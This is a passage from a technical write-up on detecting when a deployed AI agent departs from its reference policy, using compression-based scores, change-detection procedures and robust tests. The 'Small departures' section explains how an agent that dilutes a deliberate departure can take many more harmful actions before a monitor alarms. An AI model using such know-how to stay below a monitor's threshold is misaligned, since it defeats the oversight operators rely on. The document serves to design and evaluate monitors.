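Their first check supports the planning rule. Each observation was a count of successes in eight trials, with a success probability of 0.2 under the null and 0.5 under the alternative. Dividing the threshold by the drift predicted average delays of 17.5, 25.4 and 38.1 observations at three thresholds. In simulation, the KT test's average delays were 21.2, 27.7 and 37.6. The prediction ignores redundancy, which may be why it underestimates the delay most at the lowest threshold. This departure is very easy to detect, since its divergence per observation is about 24 times that of the running example. In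 tests on this distribution and on a biased coin, the KT test also needed fewer observations on average than Hoeffding's test.

The comparison of codes used continuous data rounded to eight bits, which allows up to 256 symbols. The error below is the average of the false-alarm and missed-detection rates. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

| Data | LZ78 | KT |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, change in variance | error never below 0.3 | never below 0.23; much better after an adjustment |
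| Lognormal | error never below 0.1 | good after the adjustment |
| Pareto | comparable to KT | comparable to LZ78 after the adjustment |

Sreedharan and Sharma attribute the KT test's advantage to its redundancy shrinking faster. However, the unadjusted KT test did poorly too, probably because of the large alphabet. A 256-symbol alphabet has 255 free probabilities to learn, and a sequential test is meant to stop long before most symbols have appeared even once.

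The adjustment adds 3/2 instead of 1/2 to each symbol's count in the numerator of the KT formula but leaves the denominator unchanged, so the predicted probabilities add up to more than one. For the four-action agent, each possible first action gets a probability of 0.75, for a total of 3. The paper's false-alarm theorem covers only prefix-free codes, and no prefix-free code has the lengths computed from these probabilities.

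The adjustment multiplies the score by 2c + 1 for each distinct action that occurs c times. On a typical 200-action log from a well-behaved agent, the total multiplier is 201 × 121 × 61 × 21, or about 31 million, which raises the score from 1/1,800 to about 17,000. Subtracting λ/2 per action offsets only part of this increase. With λ at 0.0755, an ordinary log of 25 reads, 15 searches, 8 writes and 2 runs would score about 93, just below the 1% threshold of 100.

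LZ78's code lengths are too long for short logs, so Sreedharan and Sharma describe adding an estimate of the total redundancy to the log score. Their printed formula instead subtracts the estimate, and it omits the factor n needed to convert a rate per symbol into a total. Subtracting the estimate would preserve the false-alarm guarantee but make detection even slower, while adding it would break the guarantee because the shortened lengths no longer correspond to a code. With a redundancy of 1/log₂ n bits per action, the correction after 200 actions would be 26 bits, about four times the 6.64 bits needed for a 1% alarm.

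The simulations counted false alarms directly, so their error rates are still informative. But an operator who uses either correction can no longer set the threshold at 1/α and rely on the bound, and would have to set it by simulating the reference policy.

### Neural predictors

A neural network can use the whole history, including tool results, to predict the next action. Sagan and Weissman cite earlier work in which language models compressed data well but used a lot of memory and computation. The planning rule depends only on the probabilities the network assigns to the departed agent's actions, not on the number of weights. A network already trained on many kinds of agent might need little further learning.

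No general formula bounds a neural network's redundancy, though, so an operator has to measure the detection delay on examples. A network trained only on the agent's normal logs will approximate the reference policy, and its score will stay near one unless it keeps learning during the run. Averaging the network's score equally with that of a KT or context-tree code guards against a poor network, because the log of the average is at most 0.69 nats below that code's own log score.

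| Code | Context for each prediction | Redundancy after n actions | Departures it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT estimator | none | ½(k − 1) ln n, plus a constant | changed action frequencies |
| Markov, order m | last m actions | ½kᵐ(k − 1) ln n, plus a constant | changed frequencies of blocks of m + 1 actions |
| Context-tree weighting | up to a chosen depth | about ½ ln n per probability in the best tree, plus up to 0.69 nats per node | the same, up to its depth |
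| LZ78 probabilities | current phrase so far | grows like n/log n | any stationary ergodic departure, eventually |
| Neural network | whole history | no general bound | whatever it has learned or can learn in time |

For a four-action agent, context-tree weighting with a small depth is probably the best default. Its code lengths are only slightly longer than the KT estimator's when the order of actions is irrelevant, and it can detect loops and repetitions that the KT estimator misses.

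### Large toolsets

A first-order code for k tools has k(k − 1) free probabilities, which is 12 for four tools, 380 for 20 and 39,800 for 200. The table applies the planning rule at α = 0.01, assuming that the departure still contributes 0.0755 nats per action and that the agent uses all tools about equally.

| Tools | Free probabilities, KT | Delay | Free probabilities, first order | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
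| 20 | 19 | 460 | 380 | 7,500 |
| 200 | 199 | 4,000 | 39,800 | 780,000 |

The lower bound is 61 actions in all four cases. An agent that takes a few dozen actions per task would complete thousands of tasks before a first-order code for 200 tools had learned enough to raise an alarm.

Tools that the agent never uses also add to the code length. *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* gives an extra ½ ln(2e), or 0.85 nats, of redundancy for each symbol that never occurs, on top of the usual formula. This explains why the log of 200 reads in the compression test took 12.3 bits. The formula gives 6.0 nats and the three unused actions add 2.5, for a total of 8.5 nats, or 12.3 bits. With a large toolset, unused tools can account for most of the redundancy. If a departed agent uses only ten of its 200 tools, the other 190 add about 305 nats to the KT redundancy over 1,000 actions, while learning the frequencies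 of the ten adds about 21.

Grouping tools is the simplest remedy. Sorting 200 tools into ten categories leaves 9 free probabilities for the KT estimator and 90 for a first-order code. Grouping may hide part of the departure, but it is often still worthwhile. Even if it halved the KL divergence, the KT delay would fall from 4,000 actions to about 620, and the first-order delay from 780,000 to about 4,800. However, grouping would hide a departure that stays entirely within one category, as in the private-key example.

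A less coarse version groups only the contexts, so the code predicts the individual tool from the category of the previous tool. With 20 tools in four categories, this reduces the number of free probabilities from 380 to 4 × 19 = 76, and the monitor can still distinguish every tool.

Monitors can also share statistics. *On Lossless Universal Compression of Distributed Identical Sources* (2012) shows that a code trained on m symbols from a source has a redundancy of only about (d/2) ln(1 + n/m) on the next n symbols from the same source, where d is the number of free probabilities. If a faulty update affects many copies of the four-action agent, and the predictor has learned from 100 actions of one affected copy, detection on the next copy takes about 72 actions instead of 130. The first copy's actions train the predictor but do not count towards the second copy's score.

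The shared data must come from an agent that has departed from the reference policy in a similar way. Counts from normal logs slow detection, because they start the predictor close to the reference policy, and new observations then have to outweigh them.

Averaging over models of several orders also helps here, because the memoryless or grouped codes can provide evidence while the first-order code for 200 tools is still learning. The operator can average a KT code on categories, a KT code on tools, a first-order code on categories and a neural predictor with equal weights. This adds at most ln 4 = 1.4 nats to the code length of the best of the four, far less than the redundancy of using the wrong one alone.

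### Small departures

None of these remedies can beat the lower bound, which becomes very high for small departures. Suppose the agent follows the departing policy for a random 10% of its actions and the reference policy for the rest. Its action probabilities become 0.49, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.06, and the divergence is

0.49 × ln(0.49/0.50) + 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.05) = −0.00990 + 0.01094 = 0.00104 nats

When the departure is ten times smaller, the lower bound on detection time rises from 61 actions to 4.61/0.00104, or about 4,400, which is 73 times as many.

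The reason is that small changes in probability nearly cancel. If a fraction ε of actions follows the departing policy q, the KL divergence is approximately

½ε² × Σ (q − p)²/p

In the example the sum is 0.22, so the divergence is about 0.11ε² and the delay is proportional to 1/ε². Gauthier and colleagues measured the same scaling in their soccer and predator games.

| Share of actions that follow the departing policy | Lower bound on delay | Delay with the KT estimator | Departing actions before the lower bound |
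|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61 | 130 | 61 |
| 50% | 210 | 550 | 105 |
| 10% | 4,400 | 16,500 | 440 |
| 1% | 420,000 | 2.2 million | 4,200 |

The last column matters most when the departure is deliberate. An agent that dilutes its departure tenfold can take seven times as many departing actions, about 44 extra code runs instead of six, before even the best monitor is likely to detect it. Dilution therefore helps the agent, unless each departing action is harmful enough for a hard rule to catch it.

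Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, model this contest as a game in which an agent collects a reward for each action until the alarm. Against a likelihood-ratio monitor that knows the agent's policy, the agent's expected total reward is about ln(1/α) times its average reward per action, divided by the KL divergence. They assume that the reference policy earns a negative average reward. An agent that departs from the reference too rarely then also earns a negative average, so its best policy is some distance from the reference. Without that assumption, an agent could increase its total indefinitely by departing less and less often.

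Uncertainty about the size of a departure adds little to the delay by comparison. In their test of whether players are in equilibrium, which bets on payoffs instead of action probabilities, Gauthier and colleagues bound the average delay by

12 × [ln b + ln(4/η) + ln 1.5] / η²

where b is the alarm threshold and η the size of the profitable deviation. The monitor does not know η and averages over all bet sizes, which accounts for the term ln(4/η). Reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the bracket, while the division by η² multiplies the bound by 100.

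An operator can solve the formula for the smallest departure a monitor could detect in time. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the operator wants an alarm within a day at the 1% level, the divergence must be at least 0.0046 nats per action, even for a monitor that is given the exact departure. In the running example, an agent reaches that divergence when it follows the departing policy for about 21% of its actions.

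## Catching a departure that begins part-way through deployment

The delays calculated so far assume that the agent departs from the reference policy at its first action. More often, a hijacking or a faulty update comes after a long period of normal behaviour. A score running since the first action reacts slowly to such a late change.

### Why an old score reacts slowly

Suppose the four-action agent follows the reference policy for 10,000 actions and then switches to the running departure. By then the KT code's redundancy has lowered its score to about 1/140,000, with no evidence of a departure to offset it. That alone would not matter much, since a code built for the departure could raise the score from there to a 1% alarm in about 220 actions.

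The larger problem is what the KT estimator has learned. It gives a run a probability of 5%, just as the reference policy does, and its estimate barely moves because each new action joins a count of more than 10,000. After T normal actions and m departed ones,

ln(score) ≈ (T + m) × KL(mixture‖p) − redundancy

where the mixture is the average of the reference and departure probabilities, weighted by T and m. The KT score depends only on the counts, so the log scores the same as one in which the departed actions are scattered at random among the normal ones.

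After T = 10,000 normal actions and m = 1,350 departed ones, the departed actions make up 11.9% of the log. In the mixture, the probability of read is 0.488 and the probability of run is 0.062. The mixture's divergence from the reference policy is 0.00146 nats per action, which totals 16.5 nats over 11,350 actions. Subtracting 12.0 nats of redundancy leaves 4.5, just short of the 4.61 needed for an alarm. The delay is therefore roughly 1,350 actions, compared with 130 for a departure at the start. After 100,000 normal actions, it would be about 4,400.

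Giving the monitor the exact form of the departure, but not its start time, makes the delay even longer. The log-likelihood ratio for the known departure falls by 0.0566 nats per normal action, so after 10,000 normal actions it has fallen by 566 nats, and raising an alarm takes about 7,600 departed actions. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) proves a similar result for a test that bets on whether new data rank unusually high or low against a reference sample. If the bet never changes, the expected delay grows in proportion to the length of the normal period.

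### CUSUM

E. S. Page's cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, dates from 1954. It stops the score from accumulating losses. Whenever the score has fallen below one, the monitor resets it to one before the next action:

new score = max(old score, 1) × q/p

CUSUM solves the problem for a known departure, because its score is never far below one when the departure begins. According to *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023), no test with the same average run length as CUSUM has a shorter worst-case delay when both distributions are known. The average run length is the expected number of actions before a false alarm. It replaces the lifetime probability of a false alarm, which a fixed threshold can't limit because a score that keeps returning to one will eventually reach any threshold by chance.

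Resetting a score when it falls below one can keep a predictor from learning. If the first action a fresh KT score sees is a read, the score halves, and the monitor would then reset it and discard the count. Even under the running departure, a KT score typically stays below one for its first 50 or so actions while it learns. The remedy is to start a separate KT score at every action, keep them all running, and use the largest.

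### Shiryaev–Roberts

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, adds the scores from all starting points instead of taking the largest. In the gambling interpretation, the gambler puts in one new unit before every action and leaves the earlier bets running. For a known departure, the total follows the rule

new score = (old score + 1) × q/p

The table applies both procedures to the six-action log from the live test, with the departure known.

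| Action | Factor | Likelihood ratio | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| read | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| run | 3 | 1.92 | 3.00 | 7.32 |
| search | 1 | 1.92 | 3.00 | 8.32 |
| run | 3 | 5.76 | 9.00 | 27.96 |
| read | 0.8 | 4.61 | 7.20 | 23.17 |

Under the reference policy, the gambler has put in n units after n actions and the bets are fair, so the expected total is also n. When the alarm is raised, the expected total is at most the expected number of actions so far. If the monitor raises the alarm when the total reaches 10,000, the average run length is at least 10,000 actions.

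The CUSUM score is never larger than the Shiryaev–Roberts score, so a threshold that is valid for Shiryaev–Roberts is also valid for CUSUM. With the same threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts never raises the alarm later than CUSUM. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend Shiryaev–Roberts unless the operator can calculate a lower threshold for CUSUM. That threshold can be much lower. If every factor were one, the Shiryaev–Roberts score would reach 10,000 at action 10,000, while the CUSUM score would stay at one.

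When a new KT score starts at every action, the one that starts with the departure has to reach 10,000, or 9.21 nats. After 200 actions, it has gathered 15.1 nats of evidence, and subtracting 6.0 nats of redundancy leaves 9.1. The detection delay is therefore about 200 actions, whether the departure begins at the first action or the millionth.

### Weighted restarts

To keep the lifetime false-alarm level, the gambler must not add new money, so they divide a single unit among all future starting points and hold each share out of the betting until its starting point arrives. The share for a start at action t could be 1/[t(t + 1)], since these shares add up to one. The expected total under the reference policy then never exceeds one, and Ville's inequality applies with the usual threshold of 1/α.

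The drawback is that late starts get very small shares. The share for action 10,001 is about 10⁻⁸, so its KT score needs 18.4 nats to offset that, plus the 4.61 for a 1% alarm. After 400 departed actions, the score has gained 30.2 nats of evidence and lost 7.0 to redundancy, leaving 23.2, just above the 23.0 required.

Liu and colleagues use shares that shrink more slowly:

ln 2 × [1/ln(t + 1) − 1/ln(t + 2)]

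These also add up to one, but the share for action 10,001 is about 80 times larger, and the delay falls to about 340 actions. The next table compares the four monitors using the planning rule, counting only the score that starts with the departure. (Scores that start shortly before or after it would reduce the restarting monitors' delays a little.)

| Monitor | False-alarm guarantee | Departure at first action | After 10,000 actions | After 1,000,000 actions |
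|---|---|---|---|---|
| One KT score | 1% over lifetime | 130 | 1,350 | 14,800 |
| Restarts, shares 1/[t(t + 1)] | 1% over lifetime | 140 | 400 | 530 |
| Restarts, slower-shrinking shares | 1% over lifetime | 150 | 340 | 410 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts restarts | average run length of at least 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Weighted restarts need only 10 or 20 more actions than a single score to detect a departure that begins immediately, so there is little reason to run a single score on a long deployment.

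An operator who knows how long the agent will run can detect a departure sooner. For an agent that will take at most 20,000 actions, equal shares of 1/20,000 give a delay of about 280 actions at the 1% level.

Restarting less often also helps, since each start then gets a larger share. With a new score every 50 actions and shares of 1/[j(j + 1)] for the jth start, the score that begins at action 10,001 has a share of 1/40,602 and needs about 290 actions. If a departure begins just after a restart, the next restart may be up to 49 actions away, but detection still takes fewer than 400 actions in total. The monitor also updates only about 200 scores at that point instead of 10,000.

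### Sliding windows

A simpler remedy is to test only the last W actions, so that old behaviour drops out of the score. The window's score is one of the scores in the Shiryaev–Roberts sum, so the threshold of 10,000 gives the same average run length. It does not give a lifetime guarantee, because an agent that follows the reference policy independently at each action produces endless separate windows, and one of them will eventually reach the threshold if it is reachable at all.

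The window length W is hard to choose. A window of 100 actions filled by the departure in the running example contains 7.6 nats of evidence, but the KT estimator loses 4.9 of them to redundancy, so the score averages far below 10,000 however long the departure lasts. A window of about 200 is enough for this departure, but a departure half as large would need about 790. As Shin and colleagues point out for window-limited likelihood tests, the best length depends on how far the new distribution is from the old one, which the operator doesn't know. Restarts avoid the choice because they include every window that ends at the current action.

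### Lifetime level or average run length

An average run length of 10,000 allows about one false alarm every ten days for a well-behaved agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, which a lifetime level of 1% would not. By the millionth action, the Shiryaev–Roberts monitor in the table may have raised about 100 false alarms.

A monitor can also have a high average run length despite frequent early false alarms. One that raised an alarm at the first action 99% of the time and otherwise waited a million actions would have an average run length of about 10,000. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure can't behave like this, because Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, prove that detectors of this type have a probability of a false alarm within m actions of at most m divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 10,000, that probability is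 at most 1% over the first 100 actions and 10% over the first 1,000.

The lifetime level suits an agent whose alarm triggers something disruptive, such as a shutdown that loses a week of work. For a permanent service where someone can check an alarm in a few minutes, an average run length is usually better, because the detection delay then doesn't grow with the agent's age.

Under lifetime control, some growth is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues prove that for any monitor with lifetime level α, and any large t, there is a change time between t and 2t at which the expected delay is at least about

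(1 − α)² × ln(t/α) / (4 × KL)

This holds even if the monitor knows the departure exactly. The proof divides the actions from t to 2t into short windows. Under the reference policy, the probabilities of an alarm in each window add up to at most α, so an alarm must be very improbable in at least one window. If the departure begins at that window, an alarm is likely only if the window contains enough evidence to overcome this improbability, which takes more actions as the number of windows grows.

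The theorem's bound holds for at least one change time in each range, but not necessarily all of them, because a monitor could use most of its α on one moment and react quickly there. The bound is also numerically weak. For t = 10,000 and α = 0.01, its main term is 45 actions, less than the 61 needed to detect a known departure that begins at the first action. Saha and Ramdas prove a sharper bound for monitors that must detect a change within d actions, with high probability, at change times spread evenly up to T. Its main terms are [ln(1/α) + ln(T/d)]/KL, or about 120 actions here. The weighted restarts are therefore not optimal at this α, but their delay has the right kind of growth.

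Liu and colleagues also measured how the detection delay grows with the length of the normal period before a shift. They first used simulated numbers whose mean shifts by one standard deviation, and compared their restarting method with an earlier one that adjusts a single bet as data arrive. The earlier method's median delay rose from 24 observations when the shift was immediate to 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. The restarting method's delay rose by only 2.2 to 3.8 observations each time the normal period became 2.7 times longer.

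A second test used an image classifier's uncertainty about a stream of photographs that suddenly became corrupted. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean photographs before the corruption began, the restarting method needed 51 corrupted photographs to detect the change, and the earlier method needed 245. Neither test involved agents, and in both the shift was large enough to show within a few dozen observations.

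### Change detection with universal codes

*Sequential Change Detection through Empirical Distribution and Universal Codes* (Malik, 2021) describes a test that Jacob and Bansal created in 2008 by combining CUSUM with universal codes. The test requires the distribution before the change, but not the one after it. At each step, it calculates how many bits the code saves on the actions since each possible starting point k, then subtracts a penalty of λ bits per action. It raises an alarm when the largest result reaches log₂ γ, where γ is the threshold.

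(Malik's formula multiplies λ by the number of actions in the whole log. That would make late departures harder and harder to detect. The proof applies the same test afresh from each starting point, which calls for a penalty only on the actions since k.)

The penalty limits false alarms for any prefix-free code, including one whose lengths don't yield valid next-action probabilities. For a test started only once, Kraft's inequality implies that a normal log of n actions has at most a 2^(−nλ)/γ chance of exceeding the threshold after the penalty is subtracted. Summing over all lengths gives a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 1/[γ(2^λ − 1)]. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that if a one-off test has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most α, running a copy from every starting point gives an average run length of at least 1/α, and the worst-case delay is no longer than that of a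 single copy started at the change.

The average run length of Jacob and Bansal's test is therefore at least γ(2^λ − 1). As γ grows, the delay approaches log₂ γ/(KL − λ), where KL is the departure's divergence in bits. The penalty λ must be smaller than this divergence, which the operator doesn't know.

It also slows detection. In the running example, a penalty of 0.05 bits removes nearly half of the 0.109 bits of evidence per action, and an average run length of 10,000 requires a threshold of about 284,000. With the KT estimator, the delay would be about 490 actions, compared with 200 for Shiryaev–Roberts restarts, which need no penalty because KT probabilities are already valid.

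Jacob and Bansal's successors removed the known normal distribution. Malik's version assumes that the first n₀ symbols are normal and uses their frequencies as the reference probabilities. It treats the symbols as independent. Gulaguli, Singh and Bansal (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions*, extend this to Markov sources, so neither the normal transition probabilities nor the later ones need to be known. Their procedure has three steps:

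1. Count how often each symbol follows each other symbol in the first n₀ symbols, and use these frequencies as the reference policy.
2. For every later starting point, compute the bits that a universal code, such as LZ78 or context-tree weighting, saves against this estimate, and subtract λ per symbol.
3. Raise an alarm when the largest result reaches log₂ γ.

The theorems assume that both sources are stationary, ergodic and Markov of finite order, and that their log-likelihood ratios converge quickly to their long-run averages. Every transition the normal source can make must appear in the training data. The symbols after the change must also be independent of those before it. This is doubtful for agents, because a hijacked agent still works with the files and conversation it had before. The penalty must exceed the error in the estimated reference but stay below the divergence of the departure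 from that estimate.

Under these conditions, Gulaguli and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects the change and that its average run length has a lower bound. As γ and n₀ grow together, the ratio of its worst-case delay to the best delay possible when both distributions are known can get arbitrarily close to 1.

The optimality result requires λ to be set using the divergence of the departure, which an operator who doesn't know the departure can't do. The guaranteed average run length also has a ceiling of about 1/(2ε₀), however high the threshold, where ε₀ is the probability that the training frequencies are too inaccurate. For a guarantee of 10,000, the training frequencies must therefore be accurate enough with a probability of at least 99.995%. Gulaguli and colleagues report no experiments, so how long n₀ has to be in practice is unknown.

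### E-detectors

An e-detector generalizes the Shiryaev–Roberts score. Shin and colleagues define it as a nonnegative running score whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of observations so far, provided no change has occurred. Raising an alarm when the score reaches 1/α gives an average run length of at least 1/α, by the argument given earlier for Shiryaev–Roberts. The sum or the maximum of e-processes that start at successive actions is an e-detector. If the starting weights add up to at most one, as in the weighted restarts, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

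This turns any valid sequential test into a change detector. The observations don't have to be independent or follow a single distribution, so the reference policy can depend on the whole history. The false-alarm guarantee makes no assumption about the departure, so it holds even if an attacker watches the agent and chooses when to strike and what to do next. The delay guarantees are narrower, since Shin and colleagues generally assume that the data after the change are independent of the earlier data.

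Averages of e-detectors are e-detectors as well, so an operator can still average several codes when all of them restart at every action.

Shin and colleagues applied an e-detector to the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018, to detect a rise in the average from −1 or below to more than 1. They used no statistical model of the scores and assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points. They set the detector to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

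These e-detectors still require the operator to specify which distributions count as normal. Saha and Ramdas drop that requirement by treating the distributions before and after the change as unknown members of the same class, which is not divided into normal and abnormal members. The null hypothesis is only that a single distribution produced all the data.

The detector calculates a Shiryaev–Roberts score with each candidate distribution in the class as the reference. It raises an alarm only when the lowest score reaches the threshold, so that no single distribution can explain the log. The same construction gives a lifetime guarantee if the weights add up to one. Saha and Ramdas's version for a two-state Markov chain uses a KT predictor for each state and takes the lowest score over a range of transition probabilities.

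The detector has to rule out the possibility that the new behaviour was there all along, and only the data from before the change can do this. If the change comes too early, no detector can succeed. For a change after T observations, Saha and Ramdas bound the probability of *ever* raising an alarm under lifetime control by

[T × KL(p‖q) + ln 2] / ln(1/α)

where p is the old distribution and q the new one. In the running example, KL(p‖q) is 0.0566 nats. If the agent departs after 20 normal actions and α is 0.01, the probability of an alarm is at most 40%, however long the departure continues. A monitor with a trusted reference policy has no such limit and should use it.

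When the normal period is long, not knowing the old distribution adds little delay to detection. Saha and Ramdas simulated normally distributed data whose mean shifted by one standard deviation after 500 observations, and used a threshold of 1,000. Their detector's average delay was 17.3 observations, compared with 28.5 for an earlier method and 13.8 for the theoretical benchmark, ln(1,000)/KL.

### What one very rare action does to the score

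Suppose the agent has a fifth action, delete, with a reference probability of one in a million, and the other four probabilities are almost unchanged. The agent behaves normally for 10,000 actions without deleting anything, then uses delete several times in a row.

| Monitor | Raises an alarm at |
|---|---|
| Shiryaev–Roberts restarts, threshold 10,000 | first deletion |
| Restarts with shares 1/[t(t + 1)], α = 0.01 | second deletion |
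| One KT score since the first action, α = 0.01 | fifth deletion |

A fresh KT score gives each of the five actions a probability of 0.2, so the first deletion multiplies the score by 200,000, which exceeds the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold. In the weighted version, the same score starts with a share of 10⁻⁸ and reaches only 0.002 after the first deletion, but the second deletion raises it to about 860.

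After 10,000 actions without a deletion, the single KT score assigns a probability of 0.00005 to the next action being a deletion. The first deletion therefore multiplies the score by 50, but the score was only about one ten-millionth before that.

An action with reference probability p can multiply any of these scores by at most 1/p. Running code once can therefore multiply a score by at most 20, and after 10,000 normal actions it barely changes the single KT score.

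A monitor with a lifetime false-alarm level of 1% cannot guarantee an alarm at the first deletion if that deletion can happen at any time. A well-behaved agent has about a 1% chance of deleting something in its first 10,000 actions, so guaranteeing an alarm over that period alone would use up the entire false-alarm allowance, and the agent is certain to delete something eventually. An operator who wants an alarm at the first deletion, whenever it happens, needs a separate rule and has to accept a false alarm about once in a million actions.

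## When the reference is learned from logs or normal behaviour changes

Every false-alarm guarantee described so far holds only if the reference probabilities are right. A reference estimated from past logs is always slightly wrong, and even a perfect one becomes wrong when the agent's normal behaviour changes. A monitor that can detect any departure will also detect these errors, given enough actions.

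### How reference errors cause false alarms

Suppose the four-action agent, when it behaves as intended, really runs code 6.4% of the time instead of 5%, and reads 48.6% of the time instead of 50%. Its normal behaviour then differs from the reference policy by

0.486 × ln(0.486/0.50) + 0.064 × ln(0.064/0.05) = −0.0138 + 0.0158 = 0.0020 nats per action

After 8,000 normal actions, this error has contributed 16 nats of evidence. Subtracting the KT redundancy of 11.5 nats leaves 4.5, which is about the threshold for an alarm at the 1% level. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would therefore trigger a false alarm after about eight days, even though the operator set the lifetime false-alarm level at 1%.

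The size of the error depends on how much past data the operator has. In Hoeffding's test, the number of actions times the divergence between observed and true frequencies averages half the number of free probabilities. Dividing by the number of actions gives the average error of a learned reference:

error ≈ (free probabilities) / (2 × past actions)

A model of independent actions with four symbols has three free probabilities, so reducing its error to 0.002 takes 3/(2 × 0.002) = 750 past actions. A first-order model with 20 symbols has 380 free probabilities, so reaching the same error takes 95,000 past actions.

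More data delays the false alarm but doesn't prevent it. With 10,000 past actions, the four-symbol reference has an average error of 0.00015 nats per action, and the KT monitor raises a false alarm after about 136,000 live actions. With the 20-symbol reference learned from 95,000 actions, a first-order KT monitor raises one after about 715,000. In these examples, the false alarm comes when the live log is 7 to 14 times as long as the log used to learn the reference. When the two logs are equally long, the four-symbol error adds only 1.5 nats on average, well below the redundancy. It is therefore reasonable to replace the reference before the live log gets much longer than the log it was learned from, although a false alarm is still possible.

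### Testing against a set of references

The monitor can use a set of plausible references instead of one. The numerator of the score is still the KT probability of the log, but the denominator is the highest probability that any reference in the set assigns to the log. If the set contains the correct reference, that reference assigns the log at most this probability, so the score never exceeds the valid score computed with the correct reference alone. The false-alarm bound therefore holds whichever reference in the set is correct.

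The set can be a confidence region. If 5% of 750 past actions were code runs, a 99% confidence interval for the true share is about 3% to 7%. For simplicity, this example assumes that the operator knows the probabilities of search and write, and that read takes the rest. The interval has about a 1% chance of missing the true share, so with α at 1%, the total chance of a false alarm is at most about 2%.

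Testing against a set of references lengthens the detection delay. Shekhar's lower bound on this delay is ln(1/α) divided by the KL divergence of the departure from the nearest reference in the set. For the departure in the running example, the nearest reference is the one with the most code runs.

| Past actions | Plausible share of code runs | Divergence from the nearest reference | Lower bound on delay | Delay with KT |
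|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference known exactly | 5% | 0.0755 | 61 | 130 |
| 10,000 | 4.4% to 5.6% | 0.0634 | 73 | 160 |
| 750 | 3% to 7% | 0.0414 | 111 | 270 |

Shekhar proves that the KT version reaches the lower bound as α goes to zero. The proof requires independent actions, a finite alphabet and a convex set, which contains every mixture of its members. The monitor will never reliably detect an agent whose behaviour lies inside the set, such as one that now runs code 7% of the time.

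### Normal behaviour that varies from action to action

Using a set of references still means assuming that one member is correct throughout. If the agent's normal behaviour shifts between members, a code that adapts to those shifts could compress the data better than any one member and cause a false alarm.

Robust tests allow for such movement and measure it by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same group of actions. In the first example of this section, the distance between normal behaviour and the reference is 0.014. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) allows the probabilities of each action, given the past, to lie anywhere within a distance ε of the reference. These probabilities can change at every action, even in response to earlier ones.

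A test can tolerate this by dividing every factor by an upper bound on the average factor. Moving a probability of ε from the action with the lowest factor to the one with the highest raises the average by ε times the difference between the two factors. With the running departure's factors, which range from 0.8 to 3, and ε at 0.014, the average is at most 1 + 0.014 × 2.2 = 1.031. Dividing every factor by 1.031 makes the score valid again, but it lowers the log score by 0.030 nats per action and raises the detection delay for a known departure from 61 to about 102 actions.

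In the previous section, one deletion, a very rare action, multiplied a fresh score by 200,000. To allow for a factor that large, the monitor would have to divide every factor by about 2,800, and then no departure would trigger an alarm. Huber's 1965 test avoids this by capping the factors, so that a few corrupted observations can't dominate the result. Saha and Ramdas extend it to sets of references and alternatives, and *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) develops a sequential version for finite alphabets with guarantees on its stopping time and computation. With the cap, a single deletion no longer triggers an alarm. This is unavoidable, because a policy within 0.014 of the reference could delete something in 1.4% of its actions.

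Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, avoid using exact probabilities. They train a classifier on past samples from the normal source and from each alternative, then bet that one of the alternative labels will appear more often than the normal label. The test stays valid if the difference between live and training data is small compared with the classifier's margin. But it needs samples of every alternative, so it doesn't suit unknown kinds of departure.

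### Running the old and new versions side by side

If the old version of the agent is still available, the monitor can compare the two versions directly. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send each prompt to a baseline model and to the current one, and rate both outputs from 0 to 1 for a property such as toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier prompts, learns to tell the two sets of ratings apart. Each prompt then multiplies the score by

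[1 + φ(baseline rating) − φ(current rating)] / e^δ

The tolerance δ allows for small, harmless differences. If δ is zero and the two models behave identically, the two φ values have the same expected value for any prompt, so the average factor is one even if users start sending different prompts.

To test the method, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral to remove their safety training, producing ten altered versions of each. With a 5% false-alarm level and up to 2,000 outputs, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of repetitions.

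Often only the old log survives. The monitor can still test whether one policy could have produced both the old log and the new one, but the old log's length limits what it can detect. According to the bound in the previous section for an unknown normal distribution, a monitor with 750 past actions and a lifetime level of 1% has at most a 48% chance of *ever* detecting a departure of 0.002 nats per action. A reference learned from 750 actions has an average error of the same size. Comparing the logs directly prevents this error from causing false alarms.

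### Ranking whole sessions

Conformal test martingales do not need reference probabilities. They test whether the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed policy are exchangeable, whatever its probabilities.

The actions within a session are usually not exchangeable. Vovk (2023), in *Testing exchangeability in the batch mode with e-values and Markov alternatives*, gives a test for sequences of two symbols that compares exchangeability with an average over all two-state Markov chains. If a programming agent is working normally and strictly alternates between editing a file and running the tests, its score on Vovk's test is about 9,200 after 20 actions.

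The observations should therefore be whole sessions. These can be exchangeable if tasks arrive in no particular order and the agent carries nothing over from one session to the next. The monitor then works as follows:

1. Give each finished session a strangeness score by a fixed rule, such as its share of code runs or its reference code length per action.
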